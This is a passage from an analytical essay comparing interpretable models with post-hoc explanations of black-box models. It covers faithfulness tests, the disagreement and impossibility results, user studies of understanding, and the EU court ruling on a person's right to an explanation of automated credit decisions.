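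The example also shows why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. Suppose lender A uses the best rule and fits the simpler one to its decisions as a surrogate model. The two disagree about all 250 people in the third group, so the surrogate's fidelity is only 75%, although it predicts repayment almost as well as the best rule. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) makes this point in general terms. A surrogate has to match one model, whereas a new white-box model can be anywhere in the Rashomon set. A poor surrogate is therefore no evidence that an accurate white-box model does not exist.

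*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) concludes that when the Rashomon set is large, there is generally no trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. But nobody can list every possible model for a real problem to see how large the set is. As a rule of thumb, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends training several different kinds of model. If they perform about equally well, the set is probably large. By this test, the TabArena results are a reason for caution. If a foundation model clearly beats everything else on a bank's data, the other models may all have missed something, and their similar performance is weak evidence that a simple model could match the best one.

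### Images, sound and free text

Rudin limits her claim about similar performance to data with meaningful features. She accepts that the choice of algorithm affects performance on images and speech, where a single pixel or sound sample means nothing on its own, and she mentions the major gains deep learning has brought in computer vision.

Her answer is to build some interpretability into the network. One design compares parts of a photograph with typical parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the weighted similarities to identify the bird. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were derived from. A person can check the final sum, but a deep network still computes how similar two heads are, so the model is only partly white-box, like the concept-bottleneck models described earlier. Rudin can count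 it as interpretable because she lets the definition vary from one field to another. She relies on this broad definition when she says that no high-stakes problem she has seen needs a complete black box.

Another of Rudin's medical examples supports the case for post-hoc explanation. A network that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from portable machines. Rudin says an interpretable model would have revealed this, but adds that "even an explainable model" would have. If so, post-hoc explanation can catch some serious faults when there is no good white-box alternative.

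Free text is in between. Developers can sometimes turn it into meaningful features, for instance by counting how often a repair report mentions smoke. A simple model can use these counts, but it loses any information they leave out. Models that take the text itself as input keep more of that information, and a later section discusses whether any of them can be white-box.

### The cost of building white-box models

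A white-box model usually takes more work to build than a black box. Someone has to decide what makes a model readable in its field, prepare suitable features, and often solve a hard optimisation problem. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to build a medical scoring system by hand, adding and removing variables and rounding the points. An algorithm that searches for the best whole-number points can now solve many such problems in minutes. But Rudin admits that many organisations have nobody trained to build white-box models, and that a black box is much easier to use when the data are clean and complete.

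She replies that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model when the stakes are high. This argument is convincing for a court system or a large bank, which can spread the cost over many thousands of decisions. A small clinic may not have the money, even if the benefits to its patients would justify the expense. Free software such as InterpretML has considerably reduced the cost for tables of data. According to *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, most people who use machine learning never even try to build an interpretable model. The comparisons above suggest that trying an additive one is worthwhile.

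High stakes also strengthen the case for accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* says that in such decisions a single false positive or false negative may be too many. By that standard, a hospital should not dismiss a gap of one percentage point in accuracy, which means ten more mistakes per 1,000 patients. It would need to know whether doctors who can read the white-box model would catch at least as many mistakes as the black box avoids. These benchmarks don't measure that, because they test models without people.

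### Trade secrets and two proposed rules

Companies also have a commercial reason to prefer black boxes. A firm that charges for each prediction could lose its income if it published a model of three rules. Rudin considers this incentive a major obstacle that only policy can remove. She also sees a conflict of interest, because the company profits from the model while a prisoner suffers if its score is wrong.

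Defenders of secrecy say it prevents people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a well-designed model should reward real improvement, so that anyone who raises their credit score also becomes a better borrower. That works for late payments, but less well for a feature that is only correlated with good repayment, because an applicant could change it without becoming more likely to repay.

Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations would let a lender keep its model secret and still tell applicants what to change. Rudin considers them insufficient because the best advice depends on how much of a burden each change would be for the applicant. The lender does not know this, and the burden may change as she follows the advice.

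The stricter of two rules Rudin proposes would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Developers of interpretable models could release them to the public and receive a lump sum to replace the lost licence fees. She concedes that if governments applied the ban too broadly, companies might abandon areas where machine learning could benefit society.

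The weaker rule, which would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, fits the evidence better than a ban. A ban depends on what counts as the same performance, and Bell and colleagues' best housing models were less than one point apart by one measure and seven points apart by another. A reporting duty would require the tax office to publish both figures and defend its choice. The duty would also need to specify which interpretable methods to try, since a company could otherwise make its black box look necessary by comparing it only with a linear model.

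## Whether post-hoc explanations report what the model did

A bank that keeps its 500 trees for their accuracy needs explanations that describe those trees correctly. Rudin doubts that post-hoc methods can supply them. She argues that if an explanation matched the black box completely, the bank could use the explanation as its model, so any explanation needed alongside the black box must be wrong in some cases.

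### Fidelity and faithfulness

An explanation can also predict a model's decision correctly but give the wrong reason for it. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with two or more late payments. An analyst who cannot see this rule fits a surrogate model to the lender's decisions, and the surrogate predicts a refusal for everyone with an overdraft. The two agree on 900 of 1,000 applicants, so the surrogate has a fidelity of 90%. Even when it correctly predicts a refusal, the reason it gives is false, because the lender never looks at overdrafts. A refused applicant who pays off her overdraft because of this explanation will be refused again.

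Fidelity compares outputs, while faithfulness concerns the computation behind them. Even perfect fidelity would not guarantee faithfulness, since everyone with two late payments might happen to have an overdraft. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that some authors use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, so a reader has to check what a paper measured.

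Real models can differ in the same way. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP scores differed for a patient on whom they agreed. If one model had been used as a surrogate for the other, its fidelity would have looked good, but its reasons would have come from a different calculation than the one being explained.

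Researchers have had to test faithfulness indirectly because nobody has a list of the true reasons for a large network's output to compare an explanation with.

### Explanations of networks that had learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, an image classifier, with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output end, and recomputed the saliency maps after each step. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks were over 95% accurate on the training images but no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then compared the saliency maps from these networks with those from normally trained networks.

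Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained model.

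With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the outline of the bird in the picture remained visible. The method multiplies gradients by the input, so the outline can be seen whatever the gradients are. An analyst who judged by eye could have mistaken a map of a useless network for a sensible explanation.

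Passing these tests shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, not that it correctly reports how the network used them. Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task and the data. When a picture has one object on an empty background, there is little else for any map to highlight. The study therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the object that mattered and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The 2018 experiments still give strong reason not to judge explanations by their appearance, but weaker reason to ban particular methods.

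Some researchers still judge an explanation's faithfulness by whether it looks right. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (Kancharla, 2026) compared three methods on a small language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and rated integrated gradients highest for faithfulness because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". A person would pick the same words, so the explanation is plausible, but the network may have relied on something else.

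### When methods disagree

If several methods gave the same explanation, users might have some reason to believe it. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain an output, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They minded when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientists did not mind differences in the scores alone, because they knew that LIME and SHAP measure different things.

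Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced feature rankings that tended to reverse each other for some defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On images, agreement depended on whether the methods scored regions or single pixels. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients for many noisy copies of an image, scored pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

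Defenders can reply that the methods answer different questions, and the loan formula shows that this is sometimes true. A gradient measures how much the score changes per unit of an input. Integrated gradients, with an applicant of all zeros as the baseline, measures how many points each input added in total. For the refused applicant, both are exact:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
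|---|---|---|
| Income (30 thousand) | 0.04 | +1.2 |
| Late payments (2) | −0.8 | −1.6 |
| Years in job (3) | 0.1 | +0.3 |

The gradient ranks income last by size, while integrated gradients ranks it second. Krishna and colleagues would count this as a disagreement because the two methods share only one of their top two features, but neither method is wrong. The gradient's ranking also depends on the units. If the bank measured time in the job in months, that input would drop below income.

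This reply explains some of the disagreement, but it does not help a user who thinks both methods answer "why?". It also fails when a single method gives different explanations depending on the random seed or a setting that nobody can justify. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, asked which they would rely on, and found that they had no good way to choose. About a third of the reasons given concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were that one explanation matched intuition better. Choosing by intuition is risky because someone looking for a fault needs to notice when a model behaves unexpectedly.

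Krishna and colleagues also report that 12 of the 14 participants who had encountered the problem in their own work (86%) named either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no solution.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed training models so that explanation methods agree more about them. This would spare users from choosing between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The training also changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing one.

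### What the impossibility results prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, asked whether a person who sees only the scores can work out how the model would respond to a change in one input. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

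Suppose a model computes an applicant's approval probability from income alone. SHAP then scores income as the applicant's probability minus the average probability for a comparison group. Half the group earns 10 thousand and has a probability of 0.2, and the other half earns 30 thousand and has a probability of 0.4, so the average is 0.3. An applicant who earns 50 thousand has a probability of 0.5, so her income scores +0.2. Two models can agree on all these figures and still differ above 50 thousand. If she earned 60 thousand, her probability would rise to 0.6 in one model and fall to 0.4 in the other. Her score is +0.2 in both, so it cannot show whether earning more would help her.

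The theorem generalises this under two assumptions:

1. The input can vary continuously around the case, and the comparison data include values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
2. The family of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line segments elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no way of reading the scores can guarantee better results than random guessing. Neural networks of ordinary size satisfy the second assumption. The loan formula does not, because a straight line cannot change direction. Decision trees do not either, because their outputs change in steps.

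A guarantee has to hold for every model in the family, so a method without one might still work on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each method's scores showed if raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because they use only the model's behaviour near the case being explained. On images, no method reliably beat guessing.

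Defenders can say that SHAP was never meant to answer such questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats scores this way, as mathematical objects that follow from stated axioms and baselines. The −0.25 for late payments in the black-box lender's table is exactly what Shapley's formula defines. But people read more into the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result, which does not follow from those values.

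They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a model reacts to one input, a user can try n random values of it. If the model does react, the probability of noticing is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest effect that matters, δ is how far the input may change, and L is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five queries give a probability of 92%. The cost rises steeply when inputs can act together, and checking ten at once takes about 20,000 queries. The user also has to know L, which for a large network may be difficult.

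### Results from 2025 and 2026

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extended the negative results to more methods, including some for decision trees. It calls an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model might predict for other cases. The paper proves that even exact SHAP scores are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree. The scores become informative if the user also knows that the tree is shallow.

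Counterfactuals follow the same pattern. A lender might tell an applicant that an income of 45 thousand would give her an approval probability of 0.6, when she needs 0.5. This alone does not establish that 46 thousand would be enough. If the lender adds that the probability never changes by more than 0.01 per thousand, she knows that any income from 35 to 55 thousand would be enough. Günther and colleagues suggest supplying such extra information with explanations. They also suspect that only simple models can have useful local explanations for every case, and have proved one version of this for tabular data. If they are right, post-hoc explanations are least helpful for complex models, where they are most needed.

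*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a limit on ranking inputs by importance when they are correlated. Suppose income and rent are so closely correlated that a lender can train two equally accurate models, one relying on income and the other on rent. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and rent first for the other, so it can change when the lender retrains. A ranking that never changes must either be wrong for one of the models or leave the two inputs unordered. The paper proposes averaging the importance scores over an ensemble of models. This gives a stable description of what such models tend to use, but it doesn't tell a rejected applicant which input mattered more to the model that rejected her.

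*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports an experiment with a language model that supports the same conclusion as Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. Researchers altered 116 features inside the model and compared the effects with the features' SHAP scores. The scores correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26) and essentially not at all with their direction (−0.05). The weights of a linear probe, a much simpler tool, had a correlation of 0.41 with direction.

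Measures of faithfulness have their own disagreement problem. Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard measures can each reverse another's ranking of the same two explanations. Two of them work by deleting inputs. Sufficiency is how little the output falls when only the inputs named in the explanation remain, and comprehensiveness is how much it falls when those inputs are removed. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 0.9 risk of default because of late payments, low income and high debt. One explanation names late payments and the other names income:

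| Explanation | Risk with only this input | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Late payments is the better explanation by sufficiency, because the risk falls by only 0.2, compared with 0.4 for income. Income is the better explanation by comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the risk by 0.2, compared with 0.1 for late payments. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement that an explanation be "faithful" is incomplete. An evaluator has to say what the explanation claims about the model and justify that reading by how people will use the explanation.

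*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) splits the requirement into two conditions. The first, "agreement", requires the scores to predict what happens when someone changes the inputs. Gradient methods violate it because they measure tiny changes, while people usually have larger ones in mind. Methods that alter the input violate the second, "validity", because the altered cases are unlike the data the model was trained for. These conditions help diagnose why a method fails, but the user still has to decide which changes to the inputs matter.

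### Finding faults

An imperfect explanation can still lead a developer to a real fault, because the developer can test it. When LIME listed "Posting" among the reasons for classifying a post as atheist, anyone with access to the classifier could have deleted the word and checked whether the output changed. That check would show whether the word mattered even if LIME was wrong, and a false lead wastes only a little time. Bordt and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations for debugging and scientific exploration, and Günther and colleagues think their own results may not be a serious problem for those uses.

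Explanations are much less reliable for ruling out problems in a model. A score near zero for an input does not prove that the model ignores it. Bordt and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, then trained it again on random labels. In the case they show, the SHAP scores make it hard to tell which version had learned anything. A hospital that found nothing odd in such scores would have little reason to trust the model and should test it directly.

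### Justifying a decision to the person affected

The refused applicant cannot run such checks. Bordt and colleagues call her situation adversarial because the bank writes the explanation and would prefer that she not contest the refusal. This gives the bank an incentive to choose the explanation that is safest for itself. In a cooperative setting, such as a company debugging its own model, everyone wants the most revealing explanation.

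*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) demonstrated that someone who controls a model, such as the bank, can deliberately mislead both methods. Many explanation methods query the model on invented cases unlike any real applicant, and the owner can change the model's behaviour on those cases without altering any real decision.

But Bordt and colleagues mainly argue that the bank does not need to cheat, because it can choose the explanation method, the method's settings, the comparison data and even the model, and defend each choice as reasonable. The loan formula shows how much the comparison data matter. Suppose all the bank's applicants average half a late payment, refused applicants average two, and both groups average 40 thousand in income. Our applicant's SHAP scores are −1.2 for late payments and −0.4 for income when she is compared with all applicants, but 0 and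 −0.4 when she is compared with refused applicants. By choosing the second comparison, the bank could use correct numbers to write in its letter that income was her main problem.

Counterfactuals leave similar freedom to choose an explanation. Using a common type of black box on a German credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a boosted-tree model also worked for a logistic regression that had made the same decision.

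*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists seven faults that explanations can have, with an invented credit example for each. Some are failures of faithfulness, as when a letter cites "employment stability" although the model does not use it. Others are irrelevance, instability, incoherence, needless detail and the exposure of private information. The most troubling for the applicant is cherry-picking. In the example, a bank tells a woman that a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan would have brought approval, but does not tell her that being a man would have been enough. The bank's explanation is true of the model, so a test of faithfulness would not catch the omission. The paper does not estimate how often these faults occur.

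An outside examiner could help, but Bordt and colleagues think the explanations would then be redundant. An examiner who has no access to the model cannot check them, and one who does would do better to ignore them and test the model directly, for instance by comparing its approval rates for different groups.

This argument depends partly on their view that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output. Sheh and Monteath hold that exactly one explanation matches the process behind a decision. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a network performs one definite computation for each applicant, but the bank has to send her a summary of a few lines, and the same computation can be summarized in many ways.

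A regulator could take some of these choices away from the bank. US lenders must already tell people the "principal reasons" for a refusal, and those reasons must reflect the actual basis of the decision. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that an American bank proposed for selecting these reasons, and found that the legal setting justifies some of the procedure's choices and leaves others open. If a regulator fixed the method and the comparison group in advance, the bank could not make the switch from late payments to income described above. It could still choose, among equally accurate models, the one with the most convenient explanations.

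Bordt and colleagues expected white-box models to be less open to this kind of manipulation, but knew of no research that had tested this. With the loan formula, the bank could still send the misleading letter about income, but if it also had to publish the formula, the applicant could see that her late payments alone were the reason she was refused. With the 500 trees, the bank can safely tell her only the result of a query it has run, such as that the model would have approved the same application without the late payments. She can use that result, provided the bank does not present it as the only reason.

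## Whether people understand white-box models better

Publishing the loan formula protects an applicant from a misleading letter only if she can read the formula and apply it to her own case. Under the model-based classification, the formula is white-box no matter who reads it, while the six questions start from the reader. Researchers can test how much the reader matters by keeping a model fixed and changing only how much of it people see.

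### Pricing apartments with and without the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments of this kind with 3,800 people recruited online in the United States. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear regression. Its simpler version used two features:

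price in dollars = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

The other version kept these numbers and added six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. For ordinary apartments, the two versions gave the same price when rounded to the nearest 100,000 dollars. Some participants saw the coefficients and others saw only the inputs and the result. The first experiment had five groups:

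| What the group saw | Participants |
|---|---|
| Two features, formula visible | 248 |
| Eight features, formula visible | 247 |
| Two features, formula hidden | 247 |
| Eight features, formula hidden | 256 |
| No model | 252 |

After ten practice apartments, participants who had a model saw 12 new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

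People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately than the other groups, as advocates of simulatability would hope. But people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed least accurately, behind even those who saw no coefficients. Eight features are within the limit Rudin cites of seven, give or take two. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team had not planned this analysis, but the result appeared in both the first and second experiments.

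For the ordinary apartments, people shown a model's two-feature formula followed its predictions no more closely than people given an eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Both groups would have done better to copy the predictions. In the first experiment, people shown the two-feature formula did report more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

The most surprising result was that people who could see the model's formula corrected one of its mistakes less than people who could not. The two-feature model priced an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000 dollars. People who had the formula could see that it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The results for the other unusual apartment, which had two bathrooms, were mixed. It had sold for 649,000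 dollars, but the two-feature model predicted 1,190,000, and people with no model came closer to the sale price than people with one.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Following the model: simple visible formula against complex hidden one | Correcting its mistakes: visible against hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No significant difference | Visible worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
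| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | No significant difference | Visible worse for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before meeting the model | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Not tested | Visible worse without the warning; no significant difference with it |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction:

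weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first says 800,000 dollars, sees a prediction of 1,200,000 and settles on 1,000,000 has a weight of 0.5. The simple, visible formula did not raise this weight significantly either. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a human expert.

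There are two possible explanations for the missed mistakes. In the first two experiments, people's guess of the model's prediction stayed on the screen while they estimated the price, so those who could imitate the model well had a number in front of them that was too high. But the fourth experiment left out the guessing and the problem came back, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. The warning's effect fits that account, but the warning pointed out exactly what was odd, so it would have helped people whatever their reason for missing it.

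These results come from lay people who were paid between $1 and $2.50 to work with one kind of model. A loan officer who uses the same formula every day may learn it well. In a pilot study, people who had seen the two-feature formula began to give estimates close to the model's before they saw its prediction, apparently because they had learned the coefficients.

Transparency helped the researchers themselves, who could design apartments the model would get wrong because they could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms. A regulator who studies a formula before approving it is in a similar position, while someone working through one case after another is closer to the participants. For people who work case by case, the researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking users for their own estimate before showing the model's, and hiding the coefficients until users ask for them.

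### Whether users rank models as textbooks do

Textbooks and surveys usually rank linear regression as the easiest type of model to explain, followed by decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles and deep neural networks. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked 201 medical students to rate explanations of all five from 1 to 7. One group rated models that predicted heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and the other rated models that detected tumours in brain scans. The students saw a picture of how each model had reached a prediction, but did not know how accurate the models were.

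| Model, in textbook order | Heart: accuracy | Heart: median rating | Brain: accuracy | Brain: median rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 63% | 4 | 44% | 3 |
| Decision tree | 74% | 6 | 58% | 4 |
| Support vector machine | 82% | 3.5 | 66% | 3 |
| Random forest | 78% | 5 | 66% | 4 |
| Deep neural network | 84% | 2 | 89% | 2 |

The students' ratings fall into three groups rather than declining steadily. Trees and forests come first, models with weighted inputs second, and the deep network, which came with no explanation, last. They rated linear regression about the same as a support vector machine, which Barredo Arrieta's survey classifies as a black box.

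The forest's high rating is no evidence that anyone can understand 100 trees at once. Herm and colleagues acknowledge that the forest's 100 trees were not all shown to the students, who instead rated a picture of a tree. The result is better evidence about linear regression, because the students found a list of weights a poorer explanation than a path of tests.

The brain scan results show that a rating reveals little about a model. Each scan has 50,176 pixels, and the regression's coefficient for any one of them means nothing to a doctor. The regression was right in 44% of cases, although always answering "no tumour" would have been right in 55%. The students still gave its explanations a median rating of 3, one point higher than they gave those of the far more accurate network.

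In a second experiment, 98 people rated post-hoc explanations of the network for brain scans. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, and 6 with either a map of the areas that mattered or a set of similar scans. Explaining how a change in the scan would alter the prediction got 4, and a map of what the model looks for in general got 3. With either of the two top-rated explanations, the black-box network therefore scored higher than any white-box model had for the same scans, though the participants were different.

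Supporters of white-box models can fairly object that the study did not measure whether the explanations were faithful, or whether people understood them.

### Feeling of understanding and tested understanding

*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies. In most of the studies, explanations made people feel that they understood a model better, but the results were mixed when researchers tested their understanding, for instance by asking them to predict a model's output or identify the inputs it used.

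In one of the reviewed studies, Chromik and colleagues found that people rated their own understanding lower once they had to apply it, which suggests why the two measures differ. Psychologists call this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

The reviewed studies also have conflicting results on white-box models. Cheng and colleagues found that people who were shown how a model worked did better on tests but did not feel they understood it better. Bell and colleagues found that people were better at predicting the output of black-box models without explanations than of white-box models with SHAP scores. However, Rong and colleagues list the difference between the two kinds of model as not significant.

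Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Arora and colleagues asked some people to predict a model's output and others to edit an input until the output changed. A white-box logistic regression helped people with the second task but showed no benefit in the first. The refused loan applicant needs to do the second task, so a study that tests only prediction may underestimate how much the formula would help her.

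Rong's team drew their general conclusions largely by counting papers, so a study of 12 people can count as much as one of 1,250. There is also little evidence on black boxes. In *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey written in 2022, Ma (2024) found that most user studies used simple models and few tested explanations of complex ones on non-experts.

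The evidence is more consistent for letting people interact with a model, which improved trust, understanding and usability in the studies Rong's team reviewed. This should be easy with the loan formula, because the bank could put it on a web page where applicants change the inputs and watch the score. But *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that most explanations are still static. Newer studies have not settled the question of understanding either. For example, the 2026 comparison of XstrAI's texts relied on ratings.

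### What 10% and 46% measured

Wording also affects how well people understand information. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite figures of 10% correct answers with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. These figures are correct and come from *Using natural frequencies to improve diagnostic inferences* (Hoffrage and Gigerenzer, 1998), but that study did not involve a machine learning model. Its participants, 48 physicians in Munich and Düsseldorf, had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test result was to have the disease, for four different tests.

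A similar problem with invented numbers shows what made the difference. A bank's alarm flags borrowers who may default. In percentages, 1% of borrowers default, and the alarm flags 80% of those and 10% of the others. To find the chance that a flagged borrower will default, a loan officer has to calculate

0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.1)

In natural frequencies, 10 of 1,000 borrowers default, and the alarm flags 8 of them along with 99 of the other 990. Most of the calculation is already done, so the officer can see that 8 of the 107 flagged borrowers, or about 7%, will default.

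The study therefore supports using counts when a reader has to combine several probabilities. It does not show that the refused applicant would understand "25 out of 100 applicants like you" better than "a probability of 0.25", because she has no probabilities to combine. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, attributes an apparent conflict between two reviews to confusion over the term. One review found that people understood natural frequencies better, and the other found that natural frequencies were not the best format.

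Most people still fail to solve such problems even when the numbers are given as natural frequencies. In *Why Do We Make Statistics Harder Than They Need To Be?*, an interview, the researcher Patrick Weber cites a 2017 meta-analysis in which 24% of people solved them in that form, compared with 4% when the numbers were given as probabilities.

### A test for inherent explainability

In December 2025, *Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposed a test to replace the habit of calling whole families of models explainable. Whoever claims that a model is explainable has to produce an explanation that covers all of it. For the loan formula, the procedure would be:

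1. Draw the model as a graph, with arrows from the inputs through each calculation to the output.
2. For each part, state what it does and give evidence. One statement would be that each late payment costs 0.8 points, and the evidence is the coefficient.
3. State how the parts combine, again with evidence. Here the points add up, the bank subtracts 1, and a standard function turns the total into a probability.
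4. Check that the statements cover every part and every combination, and that the last one covers the whole model from inputs to output.

The evidence can be mathematical, or it can come from an experiment, such as removing part of a network and observing what changes. Either way, it must be a kind of evidence that the intended audience accepts. The statements need to be true only of the model, so a model can pass the test and still be wrong about the world.

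| Model | Result | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with a few inputs | Passes | A reader can grasp how the inputs add up |
| Decision tree | Passes | Each path is a rule, and exactly one applies |
| PREDICT, a heart-risk model | Passes | The paper supplies the full explanation |
| Regression with 10,000 inputs | Probably fails | No useful account of how they combine, unless they form meaningful groups |
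| Sparse neural network | May pass | Its few connections suggest where to divide it |
| Dense neural network | Usually fails | Nothing indicates where to divide it |

PREDICT estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. It was derived from the records of about 400,000 patients, and about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use it. Seventeen statements describe the model. Twelve cover one input each, such as that every additional year of age raises the risk by 7–8%. Four combine the inputs into groups such as demographics and treatment, and the last combines the groups.

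The test improves on a list of model families because it treats a small regression and a huge one differently. However, it is too lenient on decision trees. The paper rejects "all 10,000 features add up" as an explanation because it is true but gives a reader no insight. For a tree with 1,024 leaves, "exactly one path applies" is just as true and unhelpful, so such a tree should fail too.

The number of possible subsets of connections is also a weak argument against dense networks. A small network with 336 connections has about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹ subsets, far too many to search for meaningful parts, but a regression with 336 inputs has just as many, and nobody needs to search them because each input is already a sensible part. The better argument is that every unit in a dense network connects to every unit in the next layer, so the structure doesn't show where the meaningful parts are.

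According to the paper, a model that fails the test may still be explainable, because somebody may find a suitable explanation later. This suits a regulator who puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Although the test starts from a model's structure, its result depends on the audience. The paper explains PREDICT to academics who know predictive models, and treats readers' acceptance of the explanation as evidence. It does not test the explanation on doctors or patients. The apartment experiments give reason for caution, because the eight-feature formula would easily pass the test, yet the people who saw it were worse than anyone else at predicting its output.

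### What EU law requires the applicant to receive

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what this right means in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

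The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must submit it to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

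Under the ruling, a bank cannot assume that it has met its duty by sending an applicant its formula, even if the formula is a complete and faithful account of the decision. The Court was discussing complex formulas and did not decide whether sending one with three inputs would be enough. A letter telling the applicant that the bank would have approved her loan if she had made no late payments is closer to what the Court described.

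The ruling does not require white-box models, since a bank could find the same kind of statement by querying its 500 trees. But the explanation must describe the procedure the bank actually used, so relying on reasons from a surrogate model is risky.

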